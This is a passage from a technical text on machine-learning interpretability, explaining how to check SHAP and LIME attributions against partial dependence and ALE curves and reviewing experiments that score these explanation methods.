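A refit band is appropriate for checking whether a pattern would recur in a model trained on new data. Freiesleben and colleagues drew both kinds of band for a model that predicts students' maths grades, and found that most of the uncertainty came from the model. The combined band was especially wide for students with very low or very high grades in Portuguese.

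Neither band includes model bias. An analyst can use a refit band to judge where the true relation lies only by assuming that the learning method is right on average, which Freiesleben and colleagues call a strong and untestable assumption. In Heiß and colleagues' correlated simulation, the tuned XGBoost model's PD curve had a bias of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.11. A 95% refit band would typically extend about 0.2 to either side of the curve and miss the true relation along much of its length.

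## How is a check carried out, and how is a mismatch traced?

Attributions and reference curves usually come from different software with different default settings, and the defaults alone can produce a mismatch. An analyst should therefore align the two calculations before comparing their results. The check has six steps:

1. Write down the question and how large a difference would matter.
2. Use the same model, output scale and background data for both calculations.
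3. Compute the attributions and the reference curve, and estimate the error in each.
4. Convert them to the same form and centre them in the same way.
5. Measure how well they agree in direction, shape and size.
6. If the difference is too large, look for its cause, starting with the settings.

### The question and the settings

Molnar and colleagues advise analysts to state the goal of an interpretation in detail before any analysis. They show why with an XGBoost model trained on 20 features unrelated to the outcome. The model overfitted, and SHAP correctly assigned importance to the features it used. Permutation importance on test data also correctly rated every feature as irrelevant, because none improved predictions for new observations. A PD curve describes the model's output, as SHAP does, so it is a suitable reference for SHAP attributions, unlike a measure based on accuracy.

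In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose a checklist of ten things to report with any set of attributions. We have added a column explaining what each item means for the reference curve.

| Checklist item | What to record | For the reference curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The model, and whether its output is a probability or log-odds | Same model and output |
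| 2. Features | How features are defined and grouped | One curve per feature or group |
| 3. Baseline | The rows or single point that serve as the comparison | Same background rows |
| 4. Value function | Interventional or conditional SHAP; LIME's way of drawing artificial observations | PD suits interventional SHAP |
| 5. Sampling design | Which combinations of features the method evaluates | Grid values or ALE intervals |
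| 6. Guarantees | For example, whether attributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline | Same centring |
| 7. Approximation | Number of samples, random seeds, uncertainty | Number of rows, error band |
| 8. Sanity check | Whether attributions change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised | The curve should change too |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each | Measures of agreement |
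| 10. Known failure modes | For example, correlated features | Extrapolation along the curve |

Sarpong and Commey fill in the checklist for a 14-feature model of default risk. Under item 10, they report a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio. A PD curve for income would need the same warning, because computing it changes an applicant's income but leaves the ratio unchanged.

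An analyst can quickly check the output scale by adding an observation's SHAP values to the baseline. The total should equal the model's prediction on the intended scale. Selbæk and Hammer warn that TreeSHAP explains probabilities for tree classifiers from the Python library scikit-learn, so the total will not match a prediction in log-odds.

Log-odds are also a problem for tree ensembles, which can predict probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, where log-odds are infinite. The analyst has to cap the probabilities, which affects the size of every curve. Caps at 0.005 and 0.995 limit the log-odds to about ±5.3, while caps one millionth away from 0 and 1 allow about ±13.8. On one dataset where 60% of predictions were at the extremes, Selbæk and Hammer found that the cap made the PD curves describe the model worse than a constant would. Setting the cap at 1/(2T), where T is the number of trees, removed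 most but not all of the damage.

The background data matter because both SHAP and PD average over them. In the four-row example, the PD curve for x₁ has a slope of 3. If the SHAP software used only the first two rows as background, x₂ would average 0.5, and the matching PD curve would have a slope of 2. Some analysts use a single reference observation as the baseline, in which case the matching PD curve is that observation's ICE curve.

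### Centring

The two ways of centring a PD curve, on its own mean or on the mean prediction, give different results when features are dependent and interact. For the model x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂, they differ by

mean prediction − mean of the PD curve = 2 · Cov(x₁, x₂).

The factor of 2 comes from the interaction, and the covariance comes from the dependence between the features. In the four rows the covariance is 0.75, so the difference is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5.

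How to centre the PD curve depends on the comparison. A feature's interventional SHAP values average exactly zero if the same rows are explained and used as background, because every order of revealing the features has a reverse order, and the feature's contributions in the two orders cancel when averaged over the rows. A PD curve centred on its own mean also averages zero, so it is the better match for SHAP values from many observations. To split one SHAP value into its PD and ICE readings, the analyst should instead subtract the mean prediction from the curve, because the formula for the PD reading uses that mean.

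### Turning attributions into a curve

Selbæk and Hammer convert attributions into a curve by averaging them in bins of the feature:

1. Compute the feature's attribution for many observations.
2. Divide the feature's range at its quantiles, so that each bin holds about the same number of observations.
3. In each bin, average the feature values and the attributions to get one point.
4. Join the points with straight lines, and continue the curve horizontally beyond the outermost points.
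5. Subtract the curve's mean over the observations.

They used 20 bins and merged any bin with fewer than ten observations into its neighbour. A feature with only two values gets one point for each.

The next table applies this to the SHAP values of x₁ in the four-row example, with two bins of two rows each.

| | SHAP value of x₁ | PD centred on its own mean | PD minus mean prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
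| Row (0, 0) | −3.75 | −4.5 | −6 |
| Row (1, 1) | −2.25 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Row (2, 1) | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Row (3, 2) | 5.25 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Lower bin, average x₁ = 0.5 | −3 | −3 | −4.5 |
| Upper bin, average x₁ = 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

The binned SHAP values exactly match the PD curve centred on its own mean, although every individual SHAP value differs from that curve by 0.75. Averaging hides the interaction, so an analyst should also plot the individual attributions. The last column has the same shape but is 1.5 too low in both bins, solely because of centring.

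The binned curve approaches the average attribution at each feature value as the number of observations grows and the bins narrow. This average can differ from both the PD curve and the ALE curve when dependent features interact, as the formulas for average SHAP values showed.

### Turning a LIME slope into a contribution

A LIME coefficient is a slope, so it needs one more step before an analyst can compare it with a SHAP value or the height of a centred curve. Selbæk and Hammer multiply it by the distance between the observation's feature value and a reference value, for which they use the feature's mean:

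φⱼ = βⱼ · (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ).

Suppose LIME gives debt a slope of 0.4 percentage points of predicted risk per 1,000 owed. An applicant who owes 30,000 is 10,000 above the average of 20,000, so debt contributes 10 × 0.4 = 4 percentage points. If the software standardises features before fitting, the slope is per standard deviation, and the distance from the average must also be in standard deviations.

The conversion assumes that the slope is constant from the reference value to the observation. Suppose the model is f = x₁², with x₁ standard normal, and the LIME neighbourhood is narrow enough for LIME to recover the exact slope, 2x₁. The contribution is then 2x₁ · x₁ = 2x₁², or 2(x₁² − 1) after centring. The centred PD curve is x₁² − 1, so the LIME curve has the right shape but is twice as large, even though every slope is correct.

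Selbæk and Hammer found the opposite error in their experiments, where LIME curves tended to be too small. They attribute this to the ridge penalty in LIME's local regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero.

LIME bins continuous features by default, and the coefficient of a binned feature is not a slope, so this conversion does not work. Setting *discretize_continuous=False* in the Python package turns the binning off.

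The same package can also cause a sign error. For regression models, it stores the coefficients under one label and a copy with reversed signs under another. Selbæk and Hammer discovered during development that the obvious choice of label reversed every explanation. They now test their code by explaining a model whose output is known to increase with a feature and checking that LIME's coefficient for that feature is positive.

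### Measuring agreement

Let aᵢ be the attribution of one feature for observation i, and cᵢ the height of the centred reference curve at that observation's feature value. Four measures cover different kinds of agreement:

- Sign agreement is the share of observations for which aᵢ and cᵢ have the same sign.
- Rank agreement concerns several features of one prediction. The analyst orders them by the size of their attributions and again by the size of their curve readings, then computes a rank correlation such as Kendall's τ.
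- Shape correlation is the ordinary correlation between aᵢ and cᵢ, or between the binned attributions and the curve at the same feature values.
- The average gap is √( (1/n) · Σᵢ (aᵢ − cᵢ)² ), in the units of the prediction.

In the invented example below, a PD curve and a LIME curve describe the effect of debt on predicted risk, in percentage points.

| Debt | PD curve | LIME curve |
|---|---|---|
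| 5,000 | −6 | −1.5 |
| 15,000 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 35,000 | 6 | 1.5 |

All the signs agree and the correlation is exactly 1. But predicted risk rises by 12 points on the PD curve and by only 3 according to LIME, and the average gap is 3.4 points. This match is close enough for a lender who wants to know whether high debt raises the predicted risk, but not for one who wants to tell applicants how much high debt matters.

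Centring changes the average gap but not the correlation. For the SHAP values in the four-row example, the gap is 0.75 if the analyst centres the PD curve on its own mean and 1.68 if the analyst subtracts the mean prediction instead. The correlation is 0.98 in both cases.

Sign agreement is unreliable near zero, where a tiny error can reverse a sign, and a tiny error can also swap the ranks of two features with almost equal attributions. It therefore helps to leave out attributions smaller than the estimated error, and to report both the average gap and where the largest gaps occur. A gap within the curve's error band is not evidence of a mismatch.

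### Tracing a mismatch

*XALIGN* (2026), which compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on German credit data, lists several possible reasons for disagreement, including interactions, limited data and locally unstable model behaviour. Sarpong and Commey recommend ruling out technical causes first. They check that both methods explain the same output and features, compare value functions and baselines, and then measure each method's approximation error against a run with more computation. They treat a disagreement as substantive only if it remains after these checks. A comparison with a curve also requires checks for interactions and missing data.

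The analyst should confirm that the attribution and the value read from the curve are for the same observation and class. For two-class models, some software returns a set of attributions for each class, with opposite signs. A constant gap between the attribution and the curve probably comes from a difference in centring or background data, and the analyst can find out which by changing one setting at a time.

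**Sampling error.** Running KernelSHAP or LIME ten or twenty times with different random seeds shows how much the attributions vary, and drawing more samples should reduce that variation. If every KernelSHAP run uses the same background rows, the repeats don't show the error from having too few rows. For example, if a lender's predictions have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a baseline averaged over five random applicants has a standard error of about 4.5 points. With 500 applicants, it falls to about 0.45 points.

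**Interaction.** The observation's ICE curve shows whether the model treats that observation differently from the average. If the average of the PD and ICE readings equals the SHAP value, as in the four-row example, interactions explain why the SHAP value differs from the PD reading. If the two aren't equal, the cause may be an interaction among three or more features or a problem with the settings.

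To test whether a lack of data explains a mismatch, the analyst can measure the distance from each altered row behind the curve to the nearest real observation and compare it with the usual distance between neighbouring observations. The analyst can also compute an ALE curve from the same model. If PD and ALE differ, the cause could be extrapolation or an interaction between correlated features. A few extreme predictions far from any data, such as the 43 at (3, 0) in the earlier example, point to extrapolation. PD and interventional SHAP can share this error, so checking for it is worthwhile even when they agree.

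Selbæk and Hammer offer another test for dependence between features. They add up a model's PD curves to approximate its predictions, then use regression to rescale each curve. With independent features and enough data, rescaling cannot help, so an improvement on held-out data suggests dependence. At a correlation of 0.85, rescaling improved the approximation by 59% for a neural network but only 4% for a random forest, so a small improvement doesn't show that a forest's features are independent.

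**Different value functions.** If the documentation doesn't make clear whether the software computes interventional or conditional SHAP, the analyst can recompute the attributions with interventional SHAP and the same background rows as the curve. If the mismatch disappears, it came from the value function. Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional TreeSHAP as the default for tabular data, with a discussion of the conditional version when features are structurally related.

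If the mismatch remains, the analyst can look for a software error by running the same code on an additive model.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Constant gap along the whole curve | Different centring or background data | Centre both on their own means; compare baselines |
| Right shape, wrong size | Different output scale; LIME's penalty; a LIME slope applied to a curved effect | Sum of SHAP values; LIME with a weaker penalty |
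| All signs reversed | Wrong class or wrong LIME label | A model with a known direction |
| Attributions change between runs | Too few samples | More samples, several seeds |
| LIME coefficient jumps after a small change in the feature | Default bins | Turn binning off |
| Flat curve, large attributions of both signs | Opposite effects that cancel | ICE curves, regional curves |
| Different attributions at the same feature value | Interaction; with conditional SHAP, possibly only dependence | ICE curves; interventional SHAP |
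| PD and SHAP agree, but ALE differs | Shared extrapolation, or an interaction between correlated features | Distance to real observations; extreme predictions |
| Credit for a feature the model never uses | Conditional SHAP | Recompute with interventional SHAP |

Several causes can act together, so the table suggests where to look first and does not give a diagnosis.

### How applied studies have made the comparison

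Recent studies have used much looser definitions of agreement. Joachim, Sparks and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the methodological suitability of partial dependence plots and Shapley additive explanations*, compared only the direction of each feature's effect. They used data on 517,826 hip and knee replacements to train a random forest that predicted complications within 30 days from 20 features. For each feature, they checked whether the overall trend of the PD curve had the same sign as the rank correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values in 5,000 test patients.

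The signs matched for 18 of the 20 features, or 97.8% when weighted by importance. The test is lenient, because haemoglobin A1c, a measure of blood sugar, counted as a match even though the correlation between its values and its SHAP values was only −0.048. One of the two mismatched features was whether the surgery was elective. This was missing for 60.7% of the patients initially selected, and the team kept missing values as a separate category, so the sign of the correlation may depend on the number used to code them.

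Joachim and colleagues also looked at individual patients. One had an operation lasting 163 minutes, well above the 120 minutes at which the PD curve started to rise, but the SHAP value for operating time was almost zero (−0.0011). They concluded that PD curves reveal population thresholds that SHAP doesn't show. They could have used the patient's ICE curve to test whether an interaction explained the gap between the PD and SHAP values. If the model had only two-way interactions, this patient's ICE reading would be about as far below zero as the PD reading was above it.

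The patients' SHAP values for age are a reason to check the settings. According to the results section, age contributed +0.0309 for a 66-year-old and −0.0641 for a 78-year-old, although SHAP values generally rose with age (a rank correlation of 0.905). A figure caption in the same paper gives the +0.0309 to the 78-year-old, so a labelling error is possible. The paper also reports these SHAP values in log-odds but describes the curves in percentages of risk, so the sizes of the two are not directly comparable.

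Khalfa, Theinert and Hardyns (2025), in *Comparing XAI techniques for interpreting short-term burglary predictions at micro-places*, compared ALE curves with SHAP dependence plots by eye. Their XGBoost model used 76 features to predict weekly burglaries in 200-metre squares of Ghent, Belgium. The curves and plots generally showed the same directions and similar shapes, with many effects levelling off at high values. The comparison covered only the features with the highest SHAP importance, so it would have missed a feature with a strong ALE effect but small SHAP values.

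The methods agreed less well on interactions. The two-feature ALE plot for street connectivity and distance to a tram stop showed a positive effect in a limited range of connectivity, but the SHAP plot did not. The plots could differ even if both were correct, because the ALE surface contains only the interaction, while the SHAP values for connectivity also include its separate effect and its interactions with other features.

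Khalfa and colleagues also compared LIME with SHAP for four individual predictions. In most of them, humidity lowered the predicted risk according to SHAP but not according to LIME. The researchers suggest that LIME's independent perturbations and linear approximation may explain such differences. An ICE curve for each case would have shown how the model's predicted risk changed with humidity.

In *Hybrid Explainable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Sensor‐Based Detection of Metritis‐Causing Bacteria*, Safak, Uzun and colleagues (2026) applied SHAP, PD and ALE to models that detect bacteria in cows from gases in the uterus. Of their 489 observations, they held out half for SHAP but trained the models for PD and ALE on 70%. For their gradient boosting models, KernelSHAP used only five background observations. Because these settings differed, a mismatch between SHAP and a curve could come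 from the data split, the fitted model or the baseline.

Safak and colleagues scored each method instead of comparing the curves directly. They tested how well a small decision tree built from the method's top seven features reproduced the model's predictions, and whether the method's importance ranking matched the loss of accuracy when they shuffled each feature. They then kept the best-scoring method for each bacterium, but acknowledge that this does not independently validate the chosen method. Because the shuffling score measures accuracy, a correct explanation of an overfitted model can score poorly, as in Molnar and colleagues' example with 20 irrelevant features.

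None of the three studies ruled out problems from correlated features. Khalfa and colleagues discuss redundant features, and their data contained some by design, since they described eight kinds of places by both density and distance. Safak and colleagues removed features until each remaining one had a variance inflation factor below 5. This factor is 1/(1 − R²), where R² measures how well a linear regression on the other features predicts the feature. With two features, a limit of 5 still allows a correlation of up to 0.89, about as high as in simulations where PD curves failed badly. The factor also doesn't detect non-linear dependence.

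Joachim and colleagues report variance inflation factors only for a second model, which had 24 products of features as additional inputs. The median factor was 45, which they considered acceptable because products are naturally related to their components. This relationship is still a problem for PD curves, because if the software changes a patient's age without updating the product of age and health status, the model makes a prediction for a patient who cannot exist.

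## What have experiments found when curves and local explanations are scored together?

Selbæk and Hammer scored PD, ALE, SHAP and LIME on one scale by using each explanation to rebuild the model's predictions. They reason that a good description of how a model uses its features should let someone predict its output. On real data, SHAP scored highest and LIME lowest. However, SHAP scored higher than PD only when features were dependent. A high score also doesn't show that a curve isolates its feature's effect.

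### How the score works

Each explanation first becomes one centred curve per feature. PD and ALE already have this form. For SHAP and LIME, Selbæk and Hammer average the attributions in bins. The rebuilt prediction for an observation is then

g(x) = mean prediction + c₁(x₁) + … + c_p(x_p),

where cⱼ is the centred curve for feature j. An analyst would get the same number by reading the height of every curve at the observation's values and adding up the readings. The score is

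R² = 1 − (mean squared difference between g and f) / (variance of f),

computed on held-out observations. A score of 1 means that the curves reproduce every prediction, and 0 means that they do no better than the mean prediction. Scores can also be negative.

The table applies this to the four-row example. The SHAP curves have one point for each distinct feature value, and for simplicity the score uses the same four rows as the curves.

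| Row | Model's prediction | Rebuilt from PD | Rebuilt from SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |
| (2, 1) | 7 | 8.5 | 7 |
| (3, 2) | 17 | 15.5 | 17 |
| R² | | 0.94 | 1 |

Selbæk and Hammer add up the curves without adjusting them. A flexible learner could combine the curves more accurately, but it might relearn facts about the model that the explanation doesn't contain. Selbæk and Hammer also warn against predicting for a new observation by averaging the SHAP totals of its neighbours. SHAP values always add up to the prediction minus the mean prediction, so invented attributions with the same totals would score just as well.

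The experiment covered 13 real datasets, with 270 to 8,192 rows, and 9 synthetic designs. In the synthetic designs, the researchers controlled the correlation between features and the strength of interactions. For each dataset they trained random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines, and they repeated this with 20 random splits into training and test data. They used interventional SHAP for the tree models and ran LIME without bins.

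### Scores on real data

The table shows the average R² over the 13 real datasets and four types of model.

| | PD | ALE | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves added up unchanged | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.798 | 0.540 |
| Curves rescaled by regression | 0.805 | 0.806 | 0.823 | 0.762 |
| Curve values shuffled | −0.654 | −0.741 | −0.416 | −0.218 |

With unchanged curves, SHAP beat PD on 12 of the 13 datasets, by 0.096 on average. This lead is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019 after correction for multiple comparisons), but the 0.011 difference between PD and ALE could easily be chance (p = 0.78). Selbæk and Hammer suggest that avoiding extrapolation helps ALE while interactions between features hurt it, though they didn't test this.

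For the second row of the table, each curve was multiplied by a single weight, fitted by regression on the training data. The weight can change a curve's size but not its shape. Rescaling cut SHAP's lead over PD from 0.096 to 0.018 and its lead over LIME from 0.258 to 0.061, so most of the gap between the methods came from the size of their estimated effects. LIME's curves were too small because of the penalty in its local regressions.

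The averages exclude one dataset, on which the PD curves for a support vector machine predicted so much worse than the mean that this single model dominated every average. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that removing the dataset also removed the clearest real example of PD failing.

Shuffling keeps each curve's values but assigns them to the wrong feature values, which tests whether the score depends on the explanation's content. All four methods scored below zero after shuffling.

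Selbæk and Hammer similarly tested five established quality measures by damaging explanations and checking whether each measure gave the intact version a better score. Their own score did so 96.7% of the time. Faithfulness correlation, which tests whether attributions predict how the output changes when several features are set to their means, did so 98.0% of the time. But infidelity, another perturbation test, gave the shuffled curves a better score than the intact ones in about two-thirds of cases. Complexity and sparseness, which measure how concentrated the attributions are, gave the damaged explanation a better score about as often. Neither is suitable for measuring whether an explanation is correct.

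### Why PD is the best additive summary of independent features

Selbæk and Hammer prove that, if the features are independent, no additive function approximates the model better than the mean prediction plus the centred PD curves. "Better" here means a lower mean squared error. Let g be this sum and r = f − g the part of the model it misses. The proof has three steps in outline:

1. When features are independent, knowing that Xⱼ = v says nothing about the other features. The PD value is therefore the average prediction among observations with that value: PDⱼ(v) = E[ f(X) | Xⱼ = v ].
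2. Among these observations, f averages PDⱼ(v). So does g, because the mean prediction plus cⱼ(v) equals PDⱼ(v) and the other centred curves average zero. The remainder r therefore averages zero at every value of every feature.
3. It follows that r is uncorrelated with any function of a single feature, and so with any additive function. For every additive function a, the difference g − a is also additive, which gives E[(f − a)²] = E[r²] + E[(g − a)²]. This is smallest when a = g.

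The remainder consists entirely of interactions, so the gap between PD's score and a perfect score is the share of the model's variance that no set of one-feature curves could capture. If interactions account for 75% of the variance, even the best additive explanation scores 0.25.

In the experiment, SHAP scored below PD on all five synthetic designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average, which is consistent with the theorem. The formulas for SHAP predict this because interaction terms average zero at each feature value when features are independent, so the binned SHAP curve is a noisier estimate of the centred PD curve.

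When features are dependent, the first two steps of the proof fail, and another explanation can score higher than PD. On the real datasets, ALE, SHAP or LIME scored higher in 48% of the comparisons. An analyst can't treat PD's score as an upper limit unless the features are independent.

### Refitting as a sign of dependence

The theorem explains why a benefit from rescaling PD curves is a sign of dependence: with independent features, a weight of 1 is already best for each curve. Selbæk and Hammer measure the benefit on held-out data as the relative refitting gain:

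(R² after rescaling − R² before) / R² before.

The next table gives the gain for PD in the synthetic designs, in percent. The first row shows the range over the five designs with independent features.

| Correlation | Gradient boosting | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 to 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −4.1 to −1.5 | −0.4 to 0.1 |
| 0.20 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
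| 0.30 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.60 | 4.8 | 18.0 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| 0.85 | 7.1 | 59.0 | 3.9 | 38.0 |

(The design with a correlation of 0.20 predicted a number, while the others predicted a class.)

The gain was close to zero for independent features, except in random forests, where rescaling made the result slightly worse. The gain generally rose with the correlation, but by very different amounts across models. At a correlation of 0.85, the unadjusted PD curves already scored 0.885 for gradient boosting and 0.905 for the random forest, which left little to correct. They scored only 0.541 for the neural network and 0.623 for the support vector machine.

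Selbæk and Hammer suspect that smooth models distort the PD curves more because they extrapolate more wildly than trees. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the earlier experiments on extrapolation. The gain can suggest that features are dependent, but it doesn't measure how strongly. To interpret it, an analyst needs to know its usual value for that type of model.

It can also miss dependence between features. In the four-row example, the features rise together, but regression still gives both PD curves a weight of exactly 1. It can give false alarms as well, because a coarse grid or a noisy curve can also make rescaling useful.

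According to Selbæk and Hammer, leaving the curves unadjusted reduces R² by only 1% to 2% at the correlations typical of real data, but their own averages suggest a larger loss. On the 13 real datasets, rescaling raised PD's score from 0.702 to 0.805, a relative gain of about 15%. A few badly distorted curves may account for much of this gain, but an analyst can't assume the loss is small.

### A control with no explanation

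SHAP and LIME go through a binning step that PD and ALE don't need, and this step could have given SHAP its advantage. To test this, Selbæk and Hammer binned the model's predictions without computing attributions. The resulting curves are estimates of M curves, which show the average prediction among observations with a given feature value.

The M curves, which served as the control, were rescaled before scoring. Each one also includes the effects of correlated features, so adding them up unchanged would count the same effects several times. After rescaling, the control scored 0.781 on average, compared with 0.805 for PD, 0.806 for ALE and 0.823 for SHAP. It came last for all four model types, although its difference from ALE was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

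Selbæk and Hammer conclude that SHAP's advantage comes from the attributions. The control shows that binning alone can't produce SHAP's score, but it doesn't separate the effect of the attributions from that of the relations between features, which enter when the analyst averages the attributions over real observations. The control's own score also calls for caution, because M curves scored only 0.024 below PD even though they can credit a feature that the model doesn't use.

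In a further comparison, the interventional and path-dependent variants of TreeSHAP had almost identical scores, differing by 0.0004. The paper calls the path-dependent variant "conditional", but it only approximates conditional SHAP, so this result may not apply to other ways of estimating conditional SHAP.

### What a high score cannot show

The score measures how well the curves reconstruct predictions for observations like those in the data. An analyst may instead want to know what happens when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, which can produce combinations that are not in the data. An explanation that scores better can be worse for this second purpose.

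The SHAP curves in the four-row example had a perfect score, but they do worse than PD at combinations the data don't contain.

| Combination | Model's prediction | Rebuilt from PD | Rebuilt from SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 7.5 | 9 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 6.5 | 8 |

Neither set of curves can describe the interaction, but this is harder to see from the SHAP curves because they fit the particular pairs of values in the four rows.

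The same thing can happen with unlimited data. For the model f = x₁·x₂ with standard normal features and correlation ρ, both PD curves are flat, so PD scores 0. The average SHAP value of x₁ at v is ρ(v² − 1)/2, which in this model equals the ALE curve. Adding the corresponding curve for x₂ and the mean prediction gives a score of

R² = 1 − (1 − ρ²)² / (1 + ρ²).

The score is 0 for independent features, 0.55 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.98 at ρ = 0.9. It can be this high because x₂ nearly equals x₁ when the correlation is high, so the product is nearly a square. But when x₂ is held fixed, the prediction is linear in x₁, and the U-shaped SHAP curve gives the wrong direction for half of the range. The flat PD curve correctly shows that setting x₁ to the same value for every observation would give the same average prediction whatever the value, but it doesn't show individual effects either.

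Selbæk and Hammer scored the curves against actual outcomes for classification. They used the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original models, average | 0.917 |
| Additive model trained on the outcomes | 0.900 |
| SHAP curves | 0.895 |
| PD curves | 0.890 |
| Linear model trained on the outcomes | 0.883 |
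| ALE curves | 0.870 |
| LIME curves | 0.845 |

PD now ranks above ALE, and a linear model that involves no explanation scores higher than both ALE and LIME. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so some errors in their size lower R² without affecting AUC. AUC is also higher when the predictions agree better with the outcome, but a correct explanation of an inaccurate model should reproduce that model's mistakes.

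### An earlier test against known terms

Another way to score explanations is to use models whose terms are known. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) built models as sums of separate terms, some involving several features. They used GAMs and neural networks with a small network for each term. For each observation, they compared the contributions given by the explanations with the true ones.

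They used cosine distance, which is 0 if two lists of contributions are proportional and 1 if they are unrelated. The table shows the average distance for three of the explanation methods.

| Dataset | Model | PD | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| | Neural network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS criminal justice data | GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.000 |
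| | Neural network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| FICO home credit data | GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| | Neural network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.001 |

PD's large errors are surprising, because centred PD curves recover the terms of an additive model even if the features are correlated. The errors probably arose because Carmichael and Scheirer did not centre the curves. In their appendices, they describe computing each PD curve at 100 points and using its interpolated height as the feature's contribution, but they describe no centring step. For SHAP, they added the average of the true term back to each attribution to put it on the same scale as the true term.

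The raw height of a PD curve includes the averages of all the other terms. Suppose an additive model has two terms that average 5 and 0, and their true values for one observation are 6 and −1. The raw PD readings are 6 + 0 = 6 and −1 + 5 = 4. The cosine distance between (6, −1) and (6, 4) is 0.27, although both PD curves have exactly the right shape. Subtracting the mean prediction of 5 from each reading and adding the average of its own term gives 6 and −1, which reduces the distance to zero.

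Carmichael and Scheirer noticed that some explained curves had the right shape but were offset from the true ones. On the Boston data, their measure of overlap between the model's terms and single features was 0.979 out of 1, so nearly every term involved a single feature. The offset therefore probably accounts for most of the difference between 0.340 and 0.001, though only rerunning the test with centred curves would give the exact share. The result is not good evidence that PD misdescribes additive models.

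The test's handling of interactions also favoured SHAP. If a term involved two features, Carmichael and Scheirer added up the two explained contributions before comparing them with the term. When two features interact only with each other, their SHAP values always add up to their joint contribution minus its average, apart from estimation error. The sum of two PD readings leaves out the interaction. The test was therefore fair to SHAP as a way of dividing up a prediction, but it couldn't show whether SHAP had divided the interaction usefully between the two features.

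The team also generated 2,000 artificial formulas. All methods became less accurate as the number of features and the complexity of the interactions increased, and SHAP remained the most accurate. But SHAP produced explanations for 91% of the formulas, PD for 82% and LIME for only 39%, so the averages cover different sets of formulas. LIME seemed to improve as the number of features rose because it produced explanations only for the simpler formulas.

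### Known shapes and distilled curves

In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) centred the PD curves before adding them up. They point out that each uncentred curve includes the mean prediction, so the sum of p curves includes it about p times. They compared PD with averaged SHAP values and with distillation, which trains a new additive model to imitate the original model's predictions.

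The simulated data contained 50,000 observations of ten independent features. The outcome was an additive function of eight of them, with terms such as 3x₁ and x₂³. An additive model trained directly on these data had a root mean squared error of 0.02, compared with 0.14 for a large neural network and 0.46 for a small one.

Predictions rebuilt from PD or distilled curves had an error of 0.12 for the large network and 0.46 for the small one. Since an additive model can represent the true function almost perfectly, Tan and colleagues attribute the errors in the curves to the networks. The curves correctly described what each network had learned, including its mistakes.

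*Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, a 2018 paper by Tan, Caruana and colleagues, used the distilled curves to predict where the networks would fail. The large network's error rose from 0.14 to 0.17 on observations where its curves differed from the true ones. The small network's error fell from 0.48 to 0.42 where its curves matched the true ones.

When Tan and colleagues added interactions to the function, the PD, SHAP and distilled curves all included their average effect. For example, the interaction |x₃|^(2|x₄|) averages 1/(2|x₄| + 1) at a given x₄, which adds an upward peak to the curve for x₄. The interaction x₁·x₂ averages zero, so none of the curves showed it. Selbæk and Hammer's theorem explains this agreement, because all three methods estimate the same curves when features are independent.

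The methods differed more on real data. The next table shows the typical error of each set of curves in reproducing a neural network's predictions; lower values are better. The distilled curves come from small decision trees.

| Dataset | Distilled | Averaged SHAP | PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Loans | 1.74 | 4.83 | 3.85 |
| Magic telescope data | 1.78 | 2.15 | 3.17 |
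| Pneumonia | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| FICO home credit data | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Distillation did best, as expected, because it is trained to minimise this error. PD clearly beat SHAP on the loan data but clearly lost to it on the telescope data, which Selbæk and Hammer left out. SHAP's lead in Selbæk and Hammer's study therefore holds on average, with exceptions. The averaging method may also matter, since Tan and colleagues averaged the SHAP values at every distinct feature value, which gives noisier curves than wide bins do. Selbæk and Hammer didn't test other numbers of bins.

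Averaging also discarded much of the information in the individual SHAP values. On the loan data, the individual values predicted the actual loan scores with an error of 1.99, close to the network's own 1.91, but averaging them raised the error to 5.10. The individual values are accurate because they add up to each prediction, including the effects of interactions. The averaged curve's low accuracy is therefore not evidence that the individual attributions are wrong.

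Correlated features complicated a test on the bicycle data. Tan and colleagues doubled the recorded rentals for temperatures between 15 and 18, retrained the network and drew new distilled curves. A bump appeared in the curves for both temperature and feeling temperature, which have a correlation of 0.988. They conclude that additive explanations spread effects across correlated features. However, the retrained network may have used both features to learn the bump, in which case both curves described the network accurately.

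### Agreement in weather models

*Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 1* (Flora, Potvin and colleagues, 2022) compared explanation methods with each other on models for severe weather and freezing road surfaces, with no known correct explanation to check them against. Effect curves from different methods agreed closely where the data covered the feature combinations well, but feature rankings agreed less. On average, two methods shared six of their ten most important features but gave only two or three of them the same rank.

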